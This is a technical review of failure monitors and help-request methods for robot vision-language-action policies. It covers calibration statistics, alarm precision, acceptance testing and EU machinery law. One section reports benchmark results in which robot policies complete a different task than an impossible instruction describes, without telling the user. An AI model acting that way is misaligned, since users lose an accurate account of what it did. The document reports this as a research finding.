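Many rollouts can still provide little evidence about new tasks. Suppose 99 successes come from seven tasks. They provide strong evidence about further attempts at those seven, but for a new task, the relevant sample size is closer to seven than 99. If tasks arrive at random, the conformal rule can be applied to one randomly chosen success per task. With n = 7, the lowest available limit on the false-alarm rate is 1/8, or 12.5%, which requires setting the threshold at the highest of the seven scores.

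The evidence on unseen tasks in the 14 runs is limited for the same reason. The three runs that held out individual tasks shared one set of unseen tasks, and the three that held out new combinations shared another. The eight runs that held out skills each used a different set, so there were only ten distinct sets in total. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore describe these percentages as trends.

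### What recalibration can and cannot repair

If the new conditions are permanent, such as a camera on a new mount, the engineer can collect successful rollouts under them and set the threshold again. Learn-then-Test takes about a millisecond, and the monitor stays the same. The false alarm limit then holds for as long as the new conditions last.

Collecting the rollouts takes longer. *SAFE* reports success rates of 30% to 60% on new tasks, so 99 successes would require about 165 to 330 attempts. During those attempts, the robot fails often and has no valid threshold. Recalibration therefore can't protect the first attempt at a new task. Some methods avoid collecting new data by giving more weight to old rollouts that resemble the new conditions, but this fails if no old rollouts resemble them.

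A new threshold also can't make the monitor better at telling failures from successes. On unseen tasks, VLA-TuG's strictest certified thresholds had an average false alarm rate of 9.8% and caught 27% of failures in time. On seen tasks, max-conformal caught 53% at nearly the same false alarm rate. Recalibrating on the new tasks could bring the false alarm rate back to 10%, but without better training data or a better signal, the monitor would still not catch most failures in time.

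Resetting the threshold with data from normal operation can push it too low. If the robot stops at every alarm and a person takes over, nobody learns whether the policy would have succeeded alone, so the log of unaided successes contains only rollouts that stayed below the threshold. A new threshold at the 90th percentile of the scores in that log will be lower than the old one, and each further update will lower it again, until the robot stops constantly. Operators can avoid this by letting a random share of the flagged attempts continue where it is safe.

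### How likely an alarm is to be true

The false alarm rate is the probability of an alarm given that the attempt succeeds. An operator who hears an alarm needs the probability that the attempt will fail given the alarm, so a false alarm rate of 10% doesn't mean that 90% of alarms are true. *SAFE* blurs the difference between these probabilities when it treats a score outside the band as a failure "with nominal confidence 1 − α", where α is the tolerated false alarm rate.

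The probability also depends on how often the robot fails. For example, a monitor might detect 60% of failures and raise false alarms in 10% of successes over 1,000 tasks.

| | 30% of tasks fail | 5% of tasks fail |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 300 | 50 |
| True alarms | 180 | 30 |
| Successes | 700 | 950 |
| False alarms | 70 | 95 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 72% | 24% |

With a failure rate π, a detection rate T and a false alarm rate F, Bayes' rule gives:

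P(failure | alarm) = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

The monitor is the same in both columns, but three out of four alarms are false with the more reliable robot. For at least half of the alarms to be true when 5% of tasks fail, T must be at least 19 times F. If the monitor detects 60% of failures, F can be at most about 3%. Certifying a 3% false alarm rate with VLA-TuG's version of Learn-then-Test would take at least 197 successful rollouts with no false alarms.

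Podolinsky and colleagues use the same formula to compute a lower bound from their certified targets, with the early detection target as T and the false alarm target as F. The bound ranges from 58% to 71%. Its low end is about what a monitor would achieve by raising an alarm in every attempt, since the policy failed in 1,258 of 2,180 LIBERO-X rollouts, or 58%.

The lowest bound equals the failure rate because its targets for early detection and false alarms are both 15%, and the formula reduces to π when T = F. Certifying these targets therefore doesn't rule out a monitor whose alarms are unrelated to failure. The best bound, 70.7%, comes from targets of 35% early detection and 20% false alarms, and is 13 points above the failure rate. The actual results were better than the bounds. In certified runs, 80% to 93% of alarms were true on seen tasks and 68% to 86% on unseen tasks.

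These percentages don't apply to a robot with a different failure rate. If a robot fails in 5% of tasks, the targets behind the best bound guarantee only that at least 8% of its alarms are true. At the average rates VLA-TuG achieved on seen tasks for those targets (58% early detection and 10.4% false alarms), about 23% would be true. Podolinsky and colleagues suggest tracking the failure rate with a moving average during deployment, which would keep the estimate current if the rate changes slowly.

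An operator can have more reason to believe an alarm on an unfamiliar task, even though the monitor is worse there, because failures are more common. With the same targets, VLA-TuG caught 37% of failures in time on unseen tasks and raised false alarms in 15.5% of successes. If 40% of attempts at such tasks fail, about 61% of alarms are true, compared with 23% for the familiar tasks that fail 5% of the time. The monitor would still fail to catch most failures on the unseen tasks in time.

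## Turning an alarm into a request for help

A robot needs more than an alarm to get useful help. If a monitor's score crosses the threshold as the gripper closes beside the mushroom, the robot first has to reach a state where it can wait safely. Then it has to try again, ask a question or hand over control. Anyone it asks needs to know what to do.

The robot has to stop before it asks for help because, as with Hide-and-Seek, a warning may leave it only half a second to act. The right way to stop depends on the task. An arm with an empty gripper can freeze above the table, but a robot pouring water has to tilt the bottle back first, and one holding a glass over the floor must keep its gripper closed.

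### Three reasons for needing help

A robot may need help because the instruction is ambiguous, because it is impossible, or because the robot can't perform the movement. Each calls for a different response.

| Cause | Example | Useful help |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous instruction | There are two plates on the table | A short answer, such as "the blue one" |
| Impossible instruction | There is no mushroom on the table | A corrected instruction |
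| Movement the robot can't perform | The mushroom is stuck behind a pot | Another attempt, or a person who moves the arm or the pot |

The wrong kind of help wastes time. Telling a robot which plate to use does not help it reach a mushroom behind a pot, and retrying a grasp does not help if the mushroom is missing.

Most of the monitors described so far are best suited to detecting failed movements, because they learned from rollouts in which the task was clear and possible. With two plates on the table, such a monitor may not detect that the robot is moving the mushroom to the wrong one. INSIGHT's help score indicates when to call a person but not which of the three problems the robot has. VLA-TuG names a type of failure, but its first guess on new real-world tasks was hardly better than chance.

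The robot can often detect ambiguous or impossible instructions from their wording and the first image, before the arm moves.

### Choosing among a few options in words

KnowNo, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) present in *Robots That Ask For Help*, is the starting point for much of this work. It handles ambiguous instructions for robots whose next step a language model plans in words. The method has four steps:

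1. The language model reads the instruction and a list of the objects in view, and writes four possible next steps. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model has to pick one option by its letter, and the program records the probability of each letter.
3. Conformal prediction supplies a minimum probability, and the program discards all options below it.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

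The minimum probability comes from scenarios in which people have marked the correct option. The program applies the conformal rule to κ = 1 − (probability of the correct option). If, for example, the resulting threshold is 0.80 for a tolerated error rate of 15%, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.20.

In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, a robot is told to put a Coke in the drawer when there are two drawers. The table compares this instruction with a clearer one, using invented probabilities.

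| Option | "Put the Coke in the drawer" | "Put the Coke in the top drawer" |
|---|---|---|
| Put the Coke in the top drawer | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Put the Coke in the bottom drawer | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| Pick up the Coke | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| An option not listed here | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Pick up the Pepsi | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The first instruction leaves two options, so the robot asks which drawer to use, but the second leaves only one, so the robot acts without asking.

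The correct option stays in the set in at least 85% of new scenarios, so if the person always answers correctly, the robot chooses the right step at least that often. Ren and colleagues use 400 scenarios and a stricter threshold so that the 85% minimum holds with 99% confidence for the one calibration set they collected. For tasks with several steps, they calibrate on the lowest probability that the correct option receives at any step.

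In one experiment, a physical robot arm sorted toy food onto two plates according to a person's tastes, which the instruction only partly described. The target success rate was 75%. The comparison method, Simple Set, adds options from most to least probable until their total probability reaches a limit.

| Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Steps with a question | Attempts with a question |
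|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| Never asking | 41% | 38% | 0% | 0% |

Asking nearly doubles the success rate, but the robot interrupts somebody in nine out of ten attempts. Much of this is unavoidable because the task depends on the preferences of a person the robot doesn't know, such as whether they like peaches. In simulation, with a target success rate of 85%, how often the robot asked ranged from 18% for instructions that called a bowl a "receptacle" to 79% for instructions to move "a few" blocks.

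A badly calibrated language model also makes KnowNo ask for help more often, though the guarantee still holds. In a kitchen test, KnowNo asked in 86% of cases with GPT-3.5, which favoured certain answer letters regardless of the options they labelled, and in 67% with PaLM-2L. The share of correct plans was 87% with both.

The guarantee does not cover the robot's movements. In the same kitchen test, the target was 85% and 87% of the robot's plans were correct, but it completed only 76% of the tasks. A learned policy carried out most of the steps. Asking more questions about the instruction would not have closed the 11-point gap between correct plans and completed tasks.

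### Why motor commands are not a list of options

An engineer can't simply replace KnowNo's five sentences with a VLA model's actions. OpenVLA's bins allow about 7 × 10¹⁶ different actions at every step, and two samples from a flow-matching model are almost never identical. Most of these differences don't matter, since a grasp one millimetre further left is effectively the same.

Several remaining actions would therefore not show that the robot needs help. A single remaining action would not show that it can succeed without help, because every action the policy proposes may miss the mushroom. Calibration is also difficult, because a person can mark "top drawer" as correct but cannot easily judge a list of 350 motor commands. Even if the robot identified two promising lists, nobody could choose between them by reading the numbers.

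### Describing movements by their outcomes

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) solves part of this problem by comparing the movements' predicted outcomes. Its method, uncertainty-aware policy steering, draws ten samples from the policy. A single action chunk is too short to show much, so a world model predicts the images that would follow it, the policy plans its next chunk from those images, and the two steps repeat. A vision-language model then describes each predicted outcome in a sentence, such as "the robot inserts the block into the back right hole".

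The program merges identical descriptions and adds "none of the above" as an option. A second vision-language model assigns probabilities to the options, and a conformal threshold determines which remain. If only one outcome remains, the robot carries out a matching movement. If several options remain, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to steer the arm, and a small additional network later learns from the recording.

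Vision-language models tend to be too confident in this role. Suppose the instruction is to put the block in the hole on the side of the user's dominant hand, and all ten samples lead to the right hole. Asked directly, the model strongly favours that hole, although the user may be left-handed. Yuan and colleagues therefore have it list the possible intentions θ first:

P(option | instruction) = Σ_θ P(option | θ) · P(θ | instruction)

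Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model puts the chance of a right-handed user at 90% and gives 95% to the option that fits each intention. "None of the above" then receives 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 14%. If an option needs at least 10% to remain, both options remain and the robot asks.

The tests covered one simulated task, putting a nut on a peg, and two real-world tasks. The table shows success rates for ambiguous instructions. Each rate is based on 20 attempts.

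| Task | Policy alone | Choosing among samples, no questions | With questions | With questions and further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut on peg, simulated | 25% | 25% | 55% | 65% |
| Cup into bin, real | 35% | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Block into hole, real | 30% | 40% | 55% | 70% |

Questions raised success by 15 to 30 percentage points when the instruction was ambiguous. When it was clear, they changed success by only five points in either direction, which is one attempt out of 20. We would expect this pattern if the questions resolve ambiguity.

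The method does not always separate the causes. If one movement and "none of the above" both remain, the rule treats the instruction as ambiguous, and the robot asks about it. That question is right for the left-handed user but doesn't help if the robot is unsure whether the block will fit. The guarantee also assumes that the predicted images and their descriptions are correct. Yuan and colleagues note that their world model has difficulty predicting precise contact, where a policy is especially likely to need help. They tested the method on diffusion policies trained for each task. They expect it to work with any policy that can produce varied samples, including VLA models, but did not test this.

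### A VLA model with an output for asking

*CollabVLA* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds the request for help into the VLA model itself. In each cycle, the model can write a short assessment of the situation, and a small classifier uses it to choose between asking and acting. If the classifier chooses asking, the program shows the user the assessment, adds the user's reply to the instruction, and runs the model again.

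The classifier needs examples of situations where the robot should ask for help, and ordinary demonstrations contain few. Sun and colleagues generate them by adding a second similar object to a scene, inserting irrelevant camera frames, or changing the recorded actions so the attempt fails. Language models write the matching assessments. The model learns from this training to ask about unclear instructions as well as failed movements, whereas KnowNo covers only the choice of the next step.

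On 200 simulated tasks, disabling the questions lowered success from 58.5% to 50.8% for picking up objects and from 63.8% to 55.5% for opening and closing drawers. Successful attempts involved an average of 1.9 questions, compared with 3.6 for π0 and 7.2 for OpenVLA when a similar classifier was added to those VLA models.

These gains of about eight percentage points are probably optimistic. In simulation, a language model played the person, and it had a hidden script describing the scene and the goal. It was also always available, while a real user may be in another room.

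On two real arms, the model completed an average of 2.5 of four tasks per category, compared with 2.3 for π0 and 0.9 for OpenVLA, both with the added classifier. The lead over π0 is small. OpenVLA asked for help too often, while π0 had trouble turning the answers into suitable movements. A policy that has learned to ignore its instruction may also ignore the answers it receives.

CollabVLA's decision to ask has no error guarantee. Sun and colleagues themselves name a better calibrated trigger as future work.

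### When the instruction is impossible

A person asked to fetch a mushroom that isn't there would look around and say so. Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) tested how eight VLA models handle such requests in *ConflictVLA-Bench*. They kept the scenes from LIBERO tasks but changed the instructions to contradict themselves, name an absent object, describe a false spatial relation or require something physically impossible. Each of the 1,413 altered tasks has a valid counterpart, so they could compare the robot's movements with and without the false premise.

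The models have no way to refuse in words, so the best response would be to stop. To measure whether they do, Hou and colleagues compare how much closer the gripper gets to the original object in the valid and impossible tasks. If it moves 20 cm closer in the valid task and 15 cm closer in the impossible one, the approach ratio is 75%. They also measure how much smaller the commanded movements become in the impossible task. A robot that stood still would have an approach ratio of 0% and a reduction of 100%.

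The last two columns of the table cover only attempts in which the model succeeded at the valid task but did not complete the original task under the false premise.

| Model | Success, valid task | Original task completed despite false premise | Approach ratio when it failed | Reduction in movement when it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 78.7% | 22.5% | 68.7% | 37.0% |
| π0-FAST | 83.4% | 44.8% | 74.1% | 17.8% |
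| π0 | 93.1% | 57.6% | 68.8% | 13.3% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 92.1% | 63.2% | 67.7% | 19.9% |
| π0.5 | 94.5% | 77.2% | 58.6% | 19.2% |

π0.5 completed the original task in more than three quarters of the attempts even though the instruction no longer made sense. When the instruction contradicted itself, its success rate was 93.8%, compared with 95.0% for the valid version. Carrying on is not always harmful. Someone who asks for the bowl to the left of the plate, when it is on the right, probably still wants the bowl. But the user never learns that the robot did something other than what the instruction described.

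OpenVLA's approach ratio suggests that its lower figure doesn't reflect better judgement. On average, its gripper still covered more than two thirds of the usual approach before the attempt failed, a pattern Hou and colleagues call Failed Persistence. A low success rate on impossible tasks therefore isn't evidence that a model refuses them.

They also report that the first 20 movements closely resembled those in the valid task, but this is weaker evidence because a robot that refused and stood still could score about as high. Twenty steps take one second in LIBERO, and the similarity score is exp(−d/10 cm), where d is the average distance between the two paths. If the arm normally moved 5 cm in that second, a robot that stood still would average about 2.5 cm from the normal path and score 78%. The eight models averaged 65% to 85% in the failed attempts.

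Telling the models to check the premise first did not solve the problem. With such a prompt, the rate at which π0-FAST completed the original task in impossible cases fell by 20.8 percentage points, but its success rate on valid tasks fell by 38.8 points. For OpenVLA, the two rates fell by 5.4 and 20.2 points. The prompt apparently disrupted these two models in general.

Training may work better than prompting. Hou and colleagues describe an earlier paper, *Do What? Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Reject the Impossible* (Hsieh et al., 2025), in which a VLA model learned to detect false premises and reply in words with a clarification or correction before acting. An impossible instruction calls for this kind of reply because a robot that only stops leaves the user wondering whether it has broken down.

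### Retrying before asking

If the instruction is clear and possible, the robot may not need a person. *CycleVLA* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2026) divides a task into parts, such as grasping and placing, and trains the policy to output its progress through the current part along with each movement. When a part is nearly complete, a vision-language model uses two camera views to determine whether the robot should continue. If it predicts a failure, it selects the part to which the robot should return, such as grasping if the robot has dropped a mushroom.

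The robot then plays its recorded movements backwards. This returns the arm to its earlier position but not the objects, so the policy has to look at the scene again. For the new attempt, the method samples several chunks and selects the one with the smallest average distance to the others:

chosen chunk = argmin_i (1/N) Σ_j d(aᵢ, aⱼ)

If three samples would move the gripper to 10, 11 and 18 cm, their average distances to all three samples, including themselves, are 3.0, 2.7 and 5.0 cm. The robot moves to 11 cm because that sample has the smallest average. This removes outliers, but it can't help when most samples share the same mistake.

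On LIBERO-Plus, CycleVLA raised the average success rate of π0.5 from 65.0% to 86.0%, and of a diffusion version of OpenVLA from 65.2% to 72.6%. Some of this improvement may come from the additional training on parts of tasks rather than from recovery. In a more direct test of recovery, researchers interfered with a real robot during its attempts, for example by moving the target and leaving a different object in its place. The robot corrected about 80% of the resulting failures.

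When a robot goes back and tries again, the policy that made the mistake has to correct it. In *FailSafe*, Lin, Duan and colleagues (2025) instead train a second model to supply the correcting movement. They take a successful simulated movement and shift or rotate one stage of it, or make the arm stall. If the task then fails, their program uses the difference between a pose on the faulty path and one on the correct path as a possible correction. It replays the task with this correction and keeps the example only if the robot succeeds.

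This produced about 131,000 pairs of failures and corrections for three tasks with cubes. A vision-language model trained on them distinguished failing from normal attempts in 90.9% of 1,712 test cases and named the right type in 83.7%, compared with 70.1% and 19.6% for GPT-4o. The first comparison is less impressive than it looks, because a model that always reported a failure may score 76%. Qwen2.5-VL scored 24.0% on both measures, as it would by never reporting a failure if 24% of the cases were normal.

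The corrections had an average cosine similarity of 0.65 to the reference corrections, which corresponds to an angle of about 49 degrees, so a typical correction pointed roughly the right way. Lin and colleagues report that the model improved the success of three VLA models by up to 22.6% on average when it assisted them in simulation. The training errors were all small changes to a known path, so these results are little evidence of how the model would handle a larger failure, such as a mushroom that has rolled under a cupboard.

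Retrying works best when failures are due to chance. If each attempt independently has a 60% chance of success, at least one of three attempts will succeed about 94% of the time. But if the mushroom is stuck behind a pot, all three will fail, and each may push it further in. CycleVLA therefore limits the number of retries. A robot that can also ask for help could call someone after a second failure of the same kind and tell them what it has already tried.

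### What a question costs

A needless question costs a person's attention, and a missed one costs whatever the failure breaks. If p is the probability of failure, h the chance that help prevents it, m the cost of the failure and c the cost of asking, the robot should ask when:

p · h · m > c, or p > c/(h · m)

Suppose a question takes 30 seconds of someone's time and the help works nine times out of ten. If the robot might drop a mushroom, which takes a minute to pick up and rinse, it should ask only when the probability of failure is above 56%. If it might drop a glass that takes half an hour to clean up and replace, it should ask when the probability is above 2%. A single threshold can't suit both tasks. The rule also needs a calibrated probability, and most failure scores aren't calibrated.

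The same times can be used to judge whether a monitor is worth having. In the earlier example of 1,000 tasks, of which 5% failed, the monitor raised 30 true and 95 false alarms. Answering all 125 would take just over an hour and prevent about 27 failures, which is worthwhile only if a failure wastes more than 2.3 minutes. The monitor would therefore be worth having for the glasses but not for the mushrooms.

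The experiments on asking for help only partly measure how much work people have to do. Ren and colleagues report that labelling 400 calibration scenarios took about 1.5 hours for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones, or about 14 and 36 seconds per scenario. This is a modest amount of time, but an engineer has to repeat the labelling when the robot moves to a different kind of household.

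Yuan and colleagues measure the share of an attempt's steps in which a person intervenes. For the cup task, the share was 6% with their method, 10% when a person watched throughout and stepped in at will, and 16% when the robot called for help whenever several copies of the policy disagreed. For the block task, the shares were 5%, 6% and 26%. But they count a question as a single step because answering is easier than steering the arm, so a question that takes ten seconds to read and answer counts the same as one brief correction with the controls. The measure also leaves out the attention of the person who watches throughout, so it understates the effort for that method too.

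KnowNo's guarantee assumes that people always answer the robot's questions correctly. If the robot asks one question in 67% of attempts, as in the kitchen test, and people answer 5% of the questions incorrectly, the guaranteed rate of correct plans falls from 85% to just under 82%. The loss grows when a task requires several questions. People may also read a question less carefully after answering a series of unnecessary ones.

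## Deciding whether the self-assessment is reliable enough to deploy

In the earlier example of 1,000 tasks with a 5% failure rate, a monitor that caught 60% of failures and raised false alarms in 10% of successes produced 30 useful calls for help and 95 needless ones. A group of robots attempting that many tasks each day would have 20 failures a day without a timely warning.

The 30 seconds per call estimated earlier may be enough to answer a question about which plate to use. If the operator has to look at the scene, steer the arm and restart the policy, three minutes is a safer guess, and the 125 calls would take more than six hours instead of about one.

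Suppose the developer improves the policy but leaves the monitor unchanged. Suppose also that each call for help takes three minutes and that the help works nine times out of ten. The last column of the table shows how much time a failure must waste for the monitor to save time overall.

| Tasks that fail | Useful calls | Needless calls | Failures without timely warning | Operator hours | Break-even cost of a failure |
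|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 120 | 80 | 80 | 10.0 | 6 minutes |
| 5% | 30 | 95 | 20 | 6.3 | 14 minutes |
| 1% | 6 | 99 | 4 | 5.3 | 58 minutes |

Cutting the failure rate from 5% to 1% saves the operator only one hour a day, because successful attempts then cause nearly all the calls. To keep the same ratio of needless to useful calls, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 2%. The table may overstate the monitor's performance, since the failures that remain after an improvement could be the hardest to detect.

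Robots also have to wait for the operator. Suppose 30 robots share the 1,000 tasks over an eight-hour shift and one person answers the calls. With 5% of tasks failing, that person is busy 78% of the time. If calls arrive at random and each takes S minutes, the average wait is approximately:

W = ρS / (2(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the share of time the operator is busy

This gives a little over five minutes, so each robot needs a safe way to stand still for at least that long.

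### How many failures a claim needs

A vendor might claim that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of failures. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of catching n independent failures in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on m is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Showing that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of failures takes 299 failures without a miss. A policy that fails one time in 20 needs about 6,000 rollouts to produce that many failures, or 200 hours at two minutes per rollout. If the monitor misses one failure, the requirement rises to 473 failures and almost 9,500 rollouts.

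The published tests on real robots are much smaller. The table shows what each could have established if the monitor had caught every failure.

| Real-robot test | Failures in the test | Upper bound on the miss rate with no misses |
|---|---|---|
| *SAFE*, three held-out tasks | 90 | 3.3% |
| Seligmann and colleagues, one task and policy | at most about 80 | 3.7% or higher |
| Park and colleagues, one new task | at most 40 | 7.2% or higher |
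| Podolinsky and colleagues, one held-out task | about 32 | 9% |
| Lee and Har, black cup | 20 | 14% |
| Agia and colleagues, pushing a chair | 10 | 26% |

STAC missed two of the ten failures in the chair test, and with so few failures to judge from, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 51%.

Pooling tasks helps less than the totals suggest. Podolinsky and colleagues recorded 254 failures on their real robot, but these came from only eight tasks, and attempts at the same task tend to resemble one another. Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

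n_eff = n / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of failures per task and r is the correlation between results on the same task. With k = 32 and a correlation of only 0.1, the 254 failures provide about as much information as 62 independent ones, and a perfect result would show only that the miss rate is below roughly 5%. A tester therefore learns more by spreading attempts across many tasks than by repeating a few.

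Testers can collect failures faster by using a weaker policy. The policy in that experiment failed in 64% of attempts, and at this rate 299 failures take about 470 rollouts. However, the result would apply to the weaker policy's mistakes, which may be easier to recognise than those of the deployed policy.

Rejecting a poor monitor takes much less testing than accepting a good one. A monitor that catches 60% of failures has only a 0.6% chance of catching ten in a row. A tester who needs a very low miss rate can start with ten failures and continue only if the monitor catches them all. Modest claims also need less evidence. For example, if a monitor catches 60 of 100 independent failures, its true detection rate is probably between 50% and 70%.

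### An acceptance test

Before testing, the buyer writes down the required error rates, and the developer freezes the monitor and its threshold. During the test, the software records alarms without stopping the robot, so the tester sees how each attempt ends. A person with a stop button ends any attempt that becomes dangerous, and the tester counts that attempt as a failure.

| Test | What it reveals | How a weak monitor shows itself |
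|---|---|---|
| Held-out tasks | Whether the monitor recognises failures beyond its training tasks | It does well on familiar tasks and little better than chance on new ones |
| Held-out skills | Whether it can judge a kind of movement it has never seen fail | It misses failures of the new skill, such as pressing a button |
| Changed scenes | Whether alarms follow failure or mere unfamiliarity | Successes in changed scenes trigger almost as many alarms as failures |
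| Changed policy checkpoint | Whether the monitor still works after a policy update | Scores rise or fall across all attempts, whatever their outcome |
| Failures weighted by harm | Whether it catches the costly failures | It catches many failures but few of the expensive ones |
| Timing against the onset | Whether the alarm leaves time to act | It detects many failures but few before the onset |

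A buyer who judges monitors by their results on familiar tasks can choose the wrong one. One of the simpler methods that Podolinsky and colleagues tested compares the policy's activations with recorded ones. In the LIBERO-X test with held-out skills, it had the best early-detection score of all nine monitors on familiar tasks (71.2%), but it scored only 15.9% on the new skills, below the chance level of 20%. It scored somewhat higher when only individual tasks (30.6%) or combinations of familiar elements (22.3%) were new.

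For changed scenes, a tester can copy the design Zhu and colleagues used for VLA-Scope. They ran each of ten tasks 20 times under each of seven kinds of change, and chose the starting positions without looking at the outcomes. Of these attempts, 751 succeeded and 649 failed.

The tester should run the whole system, including any filter that comes before the monitor. VLA-Scope calculates a failure score only if its first classifier flags the opening scene as unusual. This filter flagged every moved camera but only 61% of changed layouts, and 85% of changed scenes overall, so in actual use about one in seven attempts in changed scenes would get no failure score. Zhu and colleagues bypassed the filter when they measured the AUROC of 85% for failure prediction.

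A policy update can change the activations that a probe uses as input. VLA-TuG takes 6.8 seconds to retrain on a single graphics card, but the engineer first needs new rollouts from the updated policy, including failures. A tester should also run the old monitor with the new policy, because someone may update the policy and forget to retrain the monitor.

To weight failures by harm, the tester assigns each failure i a cost w_i and sets d_i to 1 if the alarm came in time and 0 if it did not:

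weighted detection rate = Σ w_i d_i / Σ w_i

Suppose 45 of 50 failures are dropped mushrooms that waste one minute each, and five are broken glasses that waste 30 minutes each. Two monitors both catch 60% of the failures, but one catches 30 mushrooms and no glasses, while the other catches 25 mushrooms and all five glasses. Weighted by time wasted, their detection rates are 15% and 90%. The evaluation also needs enough examples of rare types of failure. In Podolinsky and colleagues' real-robot experiments, only about 24 of the 254 failures involved knocking over, pushing away or dropping an object.

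Seligmann and colleagues object to timing alarms against the onset of failure. Marking onsets takes a lot of work, and they consider the choice of moment arbitrary when a policy can retry, as theirs could. They instead measure how far into a failed attempt the alarm comes, as in the ReAP comparison. This is a fair way to compare monitors, but a buyer can't use it to determine whether the alarm came before the damage occurred.

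An acceptance test can record the moment of damage as well as the onset of the failure. The alarm has to come early enough for the robot to stop before the damage occurs. The monitor's update interval adds to the delay. In LIBERO-X, for example, VLA-TuG produces a new score only every 0.4 seconds.

### Evidence from working robots

The evidence on these monitors comes from simulators, laboratory robots and, for ARMOR, warehouse recordings. None of the experiments measures how often people had to step in over weeks of ordinary work. There is also little evidence on what some alarms achieve. VLA-TuG's alarm led to a corrected mushroom grasp in a demonstration, but Podolinsky and colleagues say they did not evaluate the correction method.

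A buyer should therefore ask the vendor for operating records, but an intervention rate alone can mislead. Switching off the monitor in the daily example would cut calls from 125 to zero but raise failures without warning from 20 to 50. Useful records list every attempt, every call and every failure that people discovered later, separately for each version of the policy.

A supervised trial at the buyer's site could supply much of the missing evidence. At 1,000 tasks a day and a 5% failure rate, it would produce 299 failures in six days, with the buyer's own tasks and cameras. People would have to check the outcome of all 6,000 attempts, including those without an alarm.

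### What the robot standard and EU law require

A revised version of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, appeared in February 2025. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* reports that the EU recognised it as a harmonised standard on 7 September 2026. Manufacturers who follow a harmonised standard can presume that they meet the legal requirements it covers. This recognition falls under the old Machinery Directive, which expires on 20 January 2027.

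The standard gives default reliability ratings, called performance levels, for individual safety functions. An emergency stop needs level c. A protective stop, which a safety device triggers, needs the stricter level d, and so does the function that limits the robot to a reduced speed of at most 250 mm per second. Designers can depart from these defaults after a more extensive risk assessment. Even at 250 mm per second, an arm travels 12.5 cm in half a second, the average warning Hide-and-Seek gave with OpenVLA.

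For robots that may touch people, the standard also limits force and pressure, and distinguishes between pushing a person and trapping a hand. Pressure limits matter most for sharp edges, including those of the workpiece. This is especially difficult for a general-purpose policy, because the same robot may be safe holding a sponge but not a knife.

ISO's standard *Robotics* (2025) doesn't cover consumer products or service robots in places open to the public, so it doesn't apply to a robot that folds laundry in someone's home.

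*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It defines a safety function as a function that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. A monitor that stops a robot arm before it hits someone would qualify, but one that only saves the operator from picking up dropped mushrooms probably would not.

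According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, manufacturers need a third-party assessment for safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Intertek (2025), a certification company, notes that the regulation does not define this phrase. It may cover only systems that keep learning in use, or also models that developers train once and then freeze. Most of the monitors in the published tests are frozen, so it is unclear whether they would need the assessment. Podolinsky and colleagues plan to update their monitor during use, which would make it fit the phrase more closely.

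For machines with self-evolving behaviour and varying levels of autonomy, the regulation contains several requirements that affect a robot with a learned monitor:

- The control system must keep the robot within its defined task and movement space.
- It must allow people to correct the robot at all times.
- Software that performs a safety function must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must ensure that these records remain available for one year.
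- Manufacturers must avoid monitoring work that requires lengthy concentration, so having someone stare at a screen all day is a poor remedy for a weak monitor.

The regulation also prohibits setting changes that could create a hazard, including those the machine makes while learning. A monitor that protects people would be hard to justify under this rule if it reset its own threshold.

The EU's AI Act would have added separate duties, but under an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, the Commission must instead write the relevant AI requirements into the machinery rules, with effect from 2 August 2028 (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*). These requirements include risk management, data governance and reports of serious incidents, according to Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026). The January 2027 date for the machinery regulation itself has not changed (Intertek,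 *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out*).

Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* criticises the change because AI increasingly performs functions that workers' safety depends on. An objection to the timing alone is weak, since the same amendment also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI in other regulated products to August 2028. How much protection workers lose, if any, depends on what the Commission writes into the machinery rules.

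### Whether a learned monitor can count towards safety

A safety case is the documented argument that a machine is safe enough for its intended use. Supporters of imperfect monitors can argue that even a 60% detection rate strengthens that case. In the daily example, a monitor with that rate would reduce failures from 50 to 23 if help works nine times out of ten.

This argument assumes that the monitor adds to existing protection. Suppose a person has been watching the robots and preventing 80% of failures, which leaves ten a day. If the company buys the monitor and reassigns that person, failures rise to 23 a day. A false alarm can also cause damage if it stops the robot at a bad moment, such as while pouring.

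Seligmann and colleagues say that robots in safety-critical settings, especially around people, can't rely on their monitor, VLA-FAIL, alone because it offers no formal safety guarantee. On this view, the safety case has to rest on limits to force, speed and workspace that work whether or not the monitor detects a failure.

The policy and the monitor can fail together. Suppose something partly blocks the camera in one attempt out of ten. The policy fails in 32% of these attempts and 2% of the others, or 50 times in 1,000 attempts. The monitor misses 80% of failures when the camera is partly blocked and 20% when the view is clear, so about 29 of the 50 go undetected. Someone who had measured the miss rate only with a clear view would have expected 20% of the 50, or ten. A speed limiter that reads the arm's joints doesn't depend on the camera, so it would still work when the view is blocked.

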